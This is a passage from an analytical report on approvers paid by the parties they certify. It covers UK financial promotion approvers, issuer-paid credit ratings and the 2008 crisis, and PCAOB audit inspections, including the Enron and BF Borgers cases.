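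The FCA had also promised to review its whole approach, including its decision on the ombudsman, within 24 months of the rules taking effect. It didn't present the May 2026 findings as that review and doesn't appear to have published a separate one.

### The client still chooses and pays

An unauthorised firm can still go to any approver with permission for its type of product, and still pays the approver's fee. Approvers compete for this work. Republic Europe's *The S21 Gateway*, a page on the investment platform's website, explains the new rules to unauthorised platforms and then gives reasons to choose Republic Europe as their approver.

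A conflict-of-interest rule that predates the gateway by a year requires approvers to take "all appropriate steps" to identify conflicts between themselves and their clients, and to prevent or manage them. Its wording is broad enough to include a conflict created by the fee, but the FCA introduced it because it was worried that firms would have to ask competitors to approve their adverts, and that the competitors would take advantage. Freshfields' *Promoting high risk investments the FCA's new rules* describes the final rule in the same terms. The FCA's guidance for approvers has one sentence on conflicts and doesn't mention fees. So there is no express ban on a fee that the client owes only if the approver says yes, although an approver who charged one would have to explain how it was managing the conflict.

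To see how far a firm relies on income from approvals, the FCA asks on the application form what the firm will charge and what share of its revenue will come from approvals. It then requires the firm to report its actual approval revenue every six months. But the reports give one total for all clients. An approver that earns £400,000 from a single client reports the same figure as one that earns £10,000 from each of forty clients, though only the first would lose all its approval income by refusing one client.

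Several respondents told the FCA that approving adverts was one part of carrying out a deal and had no separate price. The FCA told them to attribute a suitable share of their revenue to approval. That share could badly understate the pressure on a corporate finance adviser, which may lose its fee for the whole deal if it refuses to approve the advert.

The gateway did change approvers' incentives in one respect, because they can now lose their permission to approve adverts. A firm that does little else would lose most of its business. But such a firm also depends most on keeping its clients happy, so the threat works only if the FCA is fairly likely to catch a bad approval. A single approver may approve thousands of adverts a year, so the chance of catching a bad one depends on how often the FCA repeats something like its 2026 review.

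### The case for keeping paid approvers

The alternatives also have drawbacks. The FCA could approve every advert itself, but one approver's 60 items a week alone is about 3,000 a year, and the regulator would need staff who understood everything from crowdfunding to crypto. It could require every company that raises money from the public to become authorised, but that would be a heavy burden for a small business issuing shares once. Paid approvers let such a business reach investors without becoming a regulated firm.

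Respondents to the Treasury feared that even the gateway would cut the number of approvers too far, so that fees would rise and new industries with few willing approvers might not get approval at all. The FCA accepted that some of this could happen, and listed higher approval fees, lost sales for companies that can't advertise, and less choice for consumers among the possible costs.

The costs that the FCA could measure were small. It estimated that the reporting rules would cost all approvers combined between £0.45 million and £4.68 million over ten years. It expected 1.1 million people to benefit, so the rules would cover their cost if they saved each person between 41p and £4.25 over the decade. The FCA could not estimate the benefits. It counted only the cost of reporting, so its figures are not evidence of what a more radical change would cost.

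These are good reasons to keep private approvers, but weaker reasons to let clients choose them. The FCA now has a list of qualified firms and could assign them to clients, who would still pay. Assignment would be hardest in corporate finance, where the adviser on a deal already knows the company and a newcomer would have to repeat much of the adviser's work. Nothing in the published consultation papers suggests that the Treasury or the FCA seriously considered assignment. Both treated the old system's problem as a lack of competence and oversight, and designed the gateway to fix that.

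### Crypto firms and direct authorisation

The government is replacing most paid approval of cryptoasset adverts with direct regulation. Section 21 has applied to most of these adverts since October 2023. A crypto firm can advertise if it is authorised, if it has registered with the FCA under anti-money-laundering rules, if an authorised firm approves the advert, or if an exemption applies. Paid approval has been particularly useful to overseas firms that are neither authorised nor registered.

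From 25 October 2027, most crypto businesses serving the UK will need authorisation for the business itself. Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026) lists the activities, which include running a trading platform, dealing, arranging deals, holding cryptoassets for customers and issuing a stablecoin in the UK. Registration under the money-laundering rules will not convert into authorisation. Applications opened on 30 September 2026, and the FCA's *Cryptoasset firms* explains how long a firm without authorisation or registration can go on using an approver:

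| When the firm applies for authorisation | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027 | Use an approver until the FCA decides its application, including any extra time under the regime's saving provision |
| After 28 February 2027 but before 25 October 2027 | Use an approver until 25 October 2027. If the FCA has not decided by then, the firm may only communicate promotions relating to existing contracts, which need no approver |
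| Not before 25 October 2027 | Use an approver for now, but wind down its UK business before that date |

An authorised crypto firm can issue its own adverts and, without approver permission, approve those of an unauthorised company in its group. The FCA has told approvers not to approve adverts for anyone carrying on a regulated activity without the right permission. The change limits paid approval in crypto but does not seem to abolish it, because under that wording a business could still pay for approval if it promotes a cryptoasset without doing anything that needs authorisation.

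Authorised crypto firms will no longer need outside approval for their adverts, just as London Capital & Finance did not. But their authorisation, unlike London Capital & Finance's, will cover the business they advertise, and the FCA will supervise their finances, managers and treatment of customers as well as their marketing.

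## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

The public record on UK adverts is too thin to show whether the fee sways the approver. Credit ratings provide better evidence because two or three agencies often grade the same bond, they have done so for decades, and their ratings can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid.

A *credit rating* is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch, two of the three big agencies, use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest grade, down through AA, A and BBB to D, for default. The third, Moody's, has an equivalent scale. Most grades are divided into *notches*, such as A+, A and A-. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as *investment grade*. Many investors can't hold bonds rated below that, so the cutoff makes a rating work much like an ordinary sign-off.

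### Why investors need ratings and issuers pay for them

Banks, insurers and pension funds all work under rules that refer to credit ratings (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). An insurer, for example, must hold more capital, its own financial cushion, against a badly rated bond than against a well rated one. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings into its capital rules for securities dealers. According to Financial History (2015), it feared that firms would use unreliable agencies to get round the rules, so it created a list of agencies whose ratings counted. Moody's, S&P and Fitch joined the list immediately, and by 2000 mergers had left only those three.

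These rules created buyers who may want a high rating more than an accurate one. If two AAA bonds pay different rates of interest, an insurer may prefer the one that pays more even if it doubts that bond's rating, because the rules treat both as equally safe. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed the demand for high ratings created by such rules among its findings in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

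The rating agencies originally made their money by selling investors books of ratings, but subscribers could pass the ratings on to people who hadn't paid. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that the agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Charging issuers also meant that any investor could see a rating for free.

Rating fees are small compared with what a better rating can save the issuer. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500 and special terms for frequent customers. On a $500 million bond, that is at most $212,500. If a slightly better rating cuts the interest rate by 10 basis points, the company saves $500,000 a year.

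### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, then rose until there was no difference. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

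S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate lowered the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year per bond in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only among bonds likely to bring S&P a higher fee, or whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating.

In a reply two years later, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and earlier, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that a paying company also shows the agency its private figures. Some companies will look better on those figures, so the higher ratings could partly reflect better information. The pattern in Jiang and colleagues' data doesn't settle whether leniency or better information raised the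 ratings, since weaker companies have the most to gain both from a lenient agency and from a chance to explain themselves. The safest reading is that issuers' fees raised ratings somewhat, and that some of the rise may have been deserved.

### A few big customers

A company that issues ordinary bonds has little opportunity for approver shopping, which the industry calls *rating shopping*. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't prevent a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. The agencies couldn't rate mortgage securities from public accounts, however, so an issuer could prevent a rating by withholding the data.

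To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called *tranches*. The top tranche gets paid first and the bottom one takes the first losses. If the top tranche is $65 million of a $100 million pool, the pool must lose more than 35% before the top tranche loses anything. The bank wants the AAA-rated tranche to be as large as possible because its investors accept the lowest interest. Lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks bought them, pooled them and sliced them again, making a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO. This created a new source of demand for the lower tranches, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government.

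Banks knew a lot about the rating a deal would get before they asked for one. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain that the agencies gave their rating software free to the deals' designers. The sale usually depended on getting a specified rating. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. A bank that arranged many deals could also threaten to take the next one elsewhere, and this is the repeat business that dominated the illustration at the start of this report.

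*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) cites studies by He, Qian and Strahan and by Efing and Hau showing that agencies gave increasingly optimistic ratings to securities from issuers who brought them more business. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate investigation, said in a statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products.

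Moody's knew about the problem by 2007, when its chief executive complained in a memo that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the memo.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including one of the three big rating agencies' own model results for each. They first checked the model against a simple simulation, and the two mostly agreed. Then they compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the model with the share the agency rated AAA.

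In 84% of cases, the agency approved a larger AAA share than the share under its model. On average, it added 12.1 percentage points. In the pool described above, an extra $12 million of AAA would shrink the cushion beneath it from 35% to 23%. The weakest deals got the largest increases. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the fifth with the largest share under the model, which was 85.3%, it added almost nothing.

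Griffin and Tang found that good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, didn't explain the agency's adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades later, so the agency's judgment had made its ratings worse. Separately, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. If the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. Griffin and Tang put the difference in value at $94 million per CDO and $86 billion in all.

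This is strong evidence that the ratings were too high, but it doesn't show why. S&P pointed out in 2008 that the SEC had examined its conduct and found no evidence that it had compromised its standards to please issuers. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) comes closer to showing a motive. It found that tranches rated AAA by two agencies defaulted more often than tranches rated AAA by only one. If issuers had merely picked the more lenient of two honest agencies, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. Agencies also made larger upward adjustments when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests that they were matching each other to keep business.

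### The downgrades

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 42,625 mortgage-backed securities. In 2006 alone it did so 9,029 times, or more than 30 times each working day. The securities it rated triple-A that year were worth $869 billion, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave these figures at a 2010 hearing reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

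The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It attributed the failures at Moody's partly to pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings and the pursuit of market share, but also to bad computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. The commission's chapter *The Madness* recounts that PIMCO, a large investor, stopped managing new CDOs before the crisis, partly because it thought the agencies' methods weren't strict enough for new kinds of loan with little history.

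### How much of it was the fee?

In a statement quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P regretted that it, like many others, had not foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall. This explanation has some merit, because an agency that assumes house prices won't fall across the whole country at once will overrate mortgage securities whoever pays it. But staff at the agencies were often aware of problems with the AAA ratings, according to documents from a 2008 congressional hearing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Credit firms rated mortgage-related securities high despite knowing flaws*.

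Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also makes it hard to blame everything on the shock. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that ratings of mortgage deals contained useful information, but that the agencies' standards slipped between the start of 2005 and mid-2007. Deals with visibly riskier mortgages, or with many loans that had little paperwork, did worse than their ratings implied. An honest agency surprised by a crash would have overrated every deal, but it would have had less reason to overrate those whose risks it could already see.

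The downgrade figures probably exaggerate the money lost on mortgage securities. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Ospina and Uhlig, who estimate that losses on mortgage securities without government backing came to less than $350 billion by the end of 2013, about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. AAA securities made from subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) did comparatively well. These findings don't clear the agencies, because they don't cover the CDOs made from mortgage securities, and because investors buy AAA bonds expecting practically no losses.

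Evidence from the mortgage boom alone can't rule out that complexity caused most of the trouble. Herpfer and Maturana tested a much simpler product, corporate loans whose interest rate rises automatically if the borrower's rating falls. In one loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but one from A to A- would have cost up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its customers' interests would be equally willing to make either downgrade.

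Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when a downgrade would have cost it more. For each one-standard-deviation increase in that cost, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate. The effect was stronger among the agencies' more profitable clients. It persisted when a collapse in commodity prices hurt some borrowers so publicly that they could hardly have hidden the damage. Banks seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more for loans to borrowers with more to lose from a downgrade and were more likely to sell those loans. Later buyers did not demand the same extra interest.

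### When investors pay

Strobl and Xia compared S&P's ratings with those given to the same companies by Egan-Jones, a small American agency that for years relied on investors' subscriptions. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when it had more reason to please the company, for example because the company had a lot of short-term debt and would soon need new ratings. This is stronger evidence that issuer payment inflates ratings than a simple gap between the two agencies, which might only mean that Egan-Jones was too harsh.

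Investors can also benefit from inflated ratings. An insurer, for example, may want bonds that pay high interest but carry low capital requirements. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Douglas Lucas (2023) accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but thinks that ending it wouldn't make them accurate, because analysts' skill and judgment are also at fault.

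Having investors pay for ratings instead of issuers looks like a weak remedy when both gain from a high rating. The people who lose are often outside the transaction, such as an insurer's policyholders, and they don't choose the agency under either system.

### More agencies, higher ratings

Politicians and industry groups have often called for more competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea using the growth of Fitch, whose share of ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in each.

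As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse predictors of both default and the interest rates that investors demanded. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less to lose by being lenient.

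Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had simply grown in industries where ratings were already getting worse. They also showed that company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch was strong, so default hadn't become harder to foresee there. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

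Competition may also have different effects in other rating markets. Becker and Milbourn mention research on ratings of insurance companies, where S&P's arrival as a second agency made ratings more informative. Results for government ratings are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, did the same. It also found that regulatory pressure reduced agencies' temptation to win business with high ratings. The evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore suggestive, not conclusive, but there is little evidence that a new agency will raise them while issuers choose who rates them.

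### What Congress changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, still let issuers choose and pay the agencies that rated them. It created an office in the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. It also required agencies to publish more about their methods and past accuracy, keep sales staff away from rating decisions, and recheck the work of analysts who left to join a company they had rated. Finally, it told federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, which should reduce demand for high ratings sought only to satisfy those rules.

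The new oversight was limited because the law still bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can check whether an agency followed its procedures but can't order it to use better ones. Dodd-Frank also tried to increase the agencies' legal liability, but this failed almost at once. It removed a rule that had shielded them from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in a prospectus, and in July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Prospectuses for many asset-backed bonds had to include ratings, so new public sales stalled, and within days SEC staff said they wouldn't enforce the requirement. The agencies could refuse the liability because the market couldn't operate without them, and other approvers in that position could do the same.

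S&P and Moody's later settled government claims over their pre-crisis ratings for a combined total of more than $2.2 billion, and both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the effect they had measured, and its size was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

### The assignment board

Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy during the debate on Dodd-Frank. His amendment would have set up a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave the first rating to each new mortgage security or similar product. The board could have assigned agencies at random or by a formula, and could have sent more work to those with better records. Issuers would still have paid for these ratings, and could have bought extra ones from any agency.

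The Senate passed Franken's amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. The agencies opposed it, and when House and Senate negotiators merged their bills, they replaced the board with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system, using Franken's version unless it found a better one, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". Its staff reported in December 2012 without endorsing any option and suggested a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but no rule followed. In 2020, the Progressive Policy Institute noted that two committees advising the SEC had again been examining how agencies are paid.

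Opponents argued that assigned agencies would have less reason to improve, that investors would take a government board's choice as a government endorsement, and that the SEC would struggle to measure accuracy well enough to reward it. The last objection is serious because defaults are rare and can come many years after a rating, so a scorecard might reveal little about accuracy until a recession. Assigning agencies by lottery avoids this problem but gives a careless agency as much work as a careful one.

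The first objection is weaker because it assumes that agencies currently compete on accuracy, and the CDO evidence suggests that they competed partly on leniency. Assignment would have removed the issuer's power to punish an agency for an honest first rating. It wouldn't have corrected a bad model, and an unhappy issuer could still have bought a higher second rating, but investors would have seen both. Congress had no completed trial of assignment to consult in 2010, although researchers were already running one on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

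### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

The current worry is *private credit*, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies instead of buying bonds that trade publicly. Many of these loans have private ratings, which only the parties to the deal can see. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that US insurers held $807 billion of private, hard-to-sell bonds in 2025. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source, reports in *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026) that the use of private ratings for insurers' debt has risen tenfold since 2018.

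Private ratings get less scrutiny than public ones because rival agencies and other investors never see them, and no market price moves to suggest that a rating was wrong. *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (Royal Gazette, 2026) reports research concluding that ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate the risk. Moody's has warned about the *rated note feeder*, a fast-growing arrangement that turns a stake in a private loan fund into rated notes so that an insurer can hold less capital against it. *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports Moody's view that the credit risk is untested. Moody's may be right, but it competes with the agencies that rate these products.

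Insurers' capital requirements still depend on credit ratings, because state regulators set those requirements and Dodd-Frank's instruction to remove ratings covered only federal rules. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has defended its supervision against criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren (*Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, Claims Journal, 2026). The NAIC is also tightening its rules. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. The NAIC has separately questioned ratings on debt that pays for data centres.

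Since January 2026, NAIC analysts have also been able to challenge a rating they think is too generous and have it disregarded when regulators calculate how much capital an insurer needs. The insurer then loses the benefit of the inflated rating, but the agency that gave it keeps its fee and will suffer only if insurers start avoiding agencies whose ratings don't survive a challenge.

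## Company audits and the body that inspects auditors

In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect company auditors and judge the substance of their work. Congress later declined to give any regulator the same power over rating agencies. The PCAOB has reviewed audit files for more than twenty years, and its inspections are the longest-running large test of whether checking the approver works.

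A company's own managers prepare its accounts. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", meaning without errors big enough to affect an investor's decision. Auditors test samples of transactions and aim for "reasonable assurance", a high standard but well short of a guarantee. An auditor who doubts that the company can survive another year must add a *going concern* warning. At larger American companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on *internal controls*, the company's procedures for keeping errors and fraud out of its accounts.

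American law has required listed companies to have an independent audit since the 1930s. Until 2002, the board or the shareholders usually appointed the auditor formally, but executives did much of the choosing and negotiated the fee.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. Arthur Andersen had been Enron's auditor since 1985 and had signed off the accounts for each year Enron overstated its profits.

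Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Critics objected to the second figure because an auditor who challenged Enron's accounts would risk both fees. In February 2001, a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and kept it. An internal email that congressional investigators later released mentions their worries about Enron's accounting and the possibility that the fees from Enron would reach $100 million a year. One of Andersen's in-house accounting experts had been objecting to Enron's methods, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

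Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, and Enron brought in well under 1% of it. By Judge Easterbrook's reasoning, a firm with that much to lose should have refused to sign. But the partners who dealt with Enron worked mainly in Houston, where it was a hugely important client, and the rest of the firm bore most of the risk. Exposure did as much damage to the firm as Easterbrook supposed it would. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and hardly anything remained of the firm when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

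The Enron case makes the evidence that consulting fees worsen audits look stronger than it is. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that most studies had found no link between an auditor's consulting income and worse audits. Enron's audit fee alone would have given its auditor a reason to keep it as a client.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to a bigger fraud in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. Several of the act's rules reduce executives' control over the auditor.

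The most important change in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor to the audit committee, a group of directors who must be independent of management and can't take consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The Act also bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and several other services. They can still sell tax advice if the committee approves. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the firm's audit of that company within the previous year.

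In the illustration at the start of this report, the ban on consulting reduces v, the future business an honest auditor stands to lose. Partner rotation also reduces it for the individual partner, who can expect at most five years of fees from a client. But the firm can still expect decades of fees, and the incoming partner may be reluctant to report a colleague's mistakes from the previous five years.

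Congress also considered making companies change audit firms, but instead ordered a study, which in 2003 didn't recommend the change. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea. Opponents argued that a new firm takes years to understand a big company and is most likely to miss things while it is learning. Supporters could point out that a firm expecting to leave has less reason to please the client, and that the next firm will review its work from a new perspective. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member countries can allow longer.

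Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the client still chooses and pays the auditor, through its board's audit committee. The committee's members are more independent than the executives, but they learn about the company mainly from its managers, and an accounting scandal would embarrass them too.

### How the PCAOB works

A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the US. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. They pick some of the firm's audits, read parts of the files and question the people who did the work. If they conclude that the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, the board lists the audit in Part I.A of a public inspection report, after giving the firm 30 days to contest the draft. The board can also fine firms and partners, or bar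 them from auditing listed companies.

By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. This gives firms a reason to improve, but the problems that affect all of a firm's work may be the last ones investors learn about.

Listed companies and securities dealers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy. Companies therefore pay for the inspector as well as the auditor, but they can't choose the inspector or withhold the money. This is one reason people have proposed a similar body for AI auditors. The PCAOB's weak point is its exposure to political pressure, because the SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can dismiss members at will.

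### Does inspection improve audits?

Comparing American audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of inspections, because inspections arrived with the Act's other rules. Foreign companies listed in the US provide a better test. Their auditors must also register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had sold shares under the same American rules but differed in whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors.

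Before inspections began, auditors within the inspectors' reach showed no observable difference from those outside it. Afterwards, the auditors within reach gave more going concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their profits. The pattern held whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors tougher on their clients, because it measures the effect of being open to inspection, not only the effect of an actual inspection. It is less direct evidence that the accounts became more accurate, since an extra warning is an improvement only if the company deserved it. A country that starts admitting foreign inspectors may also be tightening other rules.

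*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* addresses the first problem for internal control audits. It found that auditors criticised by inspectors went on to give more adverse opinions on clients' controls, and gave them to companies whose accounts did contain misstatements. Audit fees also rose. The paper gives reasons why the effect might have been smaller. Inspectors don't pick audits at random, so a fault in one file may reveal little about the others, and repairing one client's audit does nothing for the rest. Earlier research had also found that audit firms didn't lose business after bad inspection reports.

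China was the most important country to keep PCAOB inspectors out, until it gave them access in 2022. From 2022 to 2025, according to Cornerstone Research (2026), 66 of the PCAOB's 134 completed cases over audit work were against foreign firms. Those 66 are more than half of all the cases it has ever completed against foreign firms.

### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB's main statistic is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the board's staff published in October 2026. Inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

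| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

An audit goes into Part I.A when the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The opinion can still be right, so these rates are not error rates for company accounts. Aobdia, who has studied inspection findings as a measure of audit quality, notes that inspectors can fault poor work even when the company's accounts are clean. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, counts one corrected set of accounts from 312 audits reviewed in 2025. Those 312 appear to be the audits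 by the six largest firms, about 40 of which went into Part I.A. The industry has an interest in this comparison, but the figures do show that badly supported audits can be much more common than wrong accounts.

Inspectors also deliberately choose risky audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. All three of the audits they faulted were among the 48. Deloitte's 2023 results don't show the same difference. Inspectors faulted nine of the 42 audits chosen for risk and three of the other 14, or 21% of each group. It is therefore unclear whether the published rates make the average audit look worse than it is. The numbers are small, and the PCAOB warns against treating any of its selections as representative.

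The rates could just as easily be too low. Inspectors read only part of each audit, and they see the auditor's files and what the company published but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The PCAOB checks whether the auditor's notes support its conclusion, whereas the second team in Gujarat returned to the factory and repeated the readings. An inspector would probably also miss a fraud that fooled the auditor, provided the auditor's records were in order.

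### BF Borgers

Fortune (2024) reported that BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, was among the ten busiest auditors of American public companies in 2023. More than 80% of its clients were too small for the large stock exchanges. In May 2024, the SEC (2024) accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of a fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings since January 2021.

Borgers had staff copy the previous year's working papers for a client, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never took place. The SEC found that at least three quarters of the filings relied on work that broke the auditing standards. The firm and its owner paid $14 million between them, without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted a permanent ban from auditing public companies.

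PCAOB inspectors had found serious problems at the firm years earlier. In 2019, they inspected nine of its audits and faulted eight. In 2021, they faulted all ten they inspected, and Fortune reported another 100% deficiency rate for 2022. The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports that one partner was responsible for 147 audits. Two people did the second review on about 96% of the firm's audits, and neither seemed to have the knowledge the job required. Everyone signed off reviews through a single shared login that left the initials "DA", whoever had done the work.

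The firm's public clients grew from 80 to 168 between the first two inspections, with no sign that the bad results put companies off. Companies this small need an audit report to file their accounts and may have few investors who ask who wrote it, so a firm that asks for little evidence can be attractive. This is Partnoy's point about rules that make people buy certificates from approvers nobody trusts.

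One of the new clients was Trump Media, which owns Donald Trump's social network. Quartz's *Trump Media’s audit firm sees its business practices come under scrutiny* reports that the company hired BF Borgers in January 2022, after its first auditor resigned within months, and that a national peer review programme had expelled BF Borgers. The sequence looks like approver shopping, but Trump Media needed a new auditor after the first one resigned.

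The inspectors found the problem at the first attempt, but the follow-up failed. The PCAOB finished its report on the 2021 inspection in December 2022, and the secrecy rule kept the findings about workload and reviewers from the public for at least another year. The SEC, not the PCAOB, closed the firm down, almost five years after the first bad inspection.

Canada acted faster once it had inspected the firm's work. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (2024) found 19 significant faults in two BF Borgers audits it inspected in 2023. That November, it banned the firm from taking new Canadian clients and ordered it to accept an outside monitor. The firm took on another client anyway, and the regulator expelled it in April 2024, less than a month before the SEC acted. When a regulator lets a bad approver grow, removing it becomes more painful. Canada's decision was easier because fewer than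 50 Canadian companies depended on the firm, while the SEC's action left hundreds looking for a new auditor at once.

### The fight over the PCAOB

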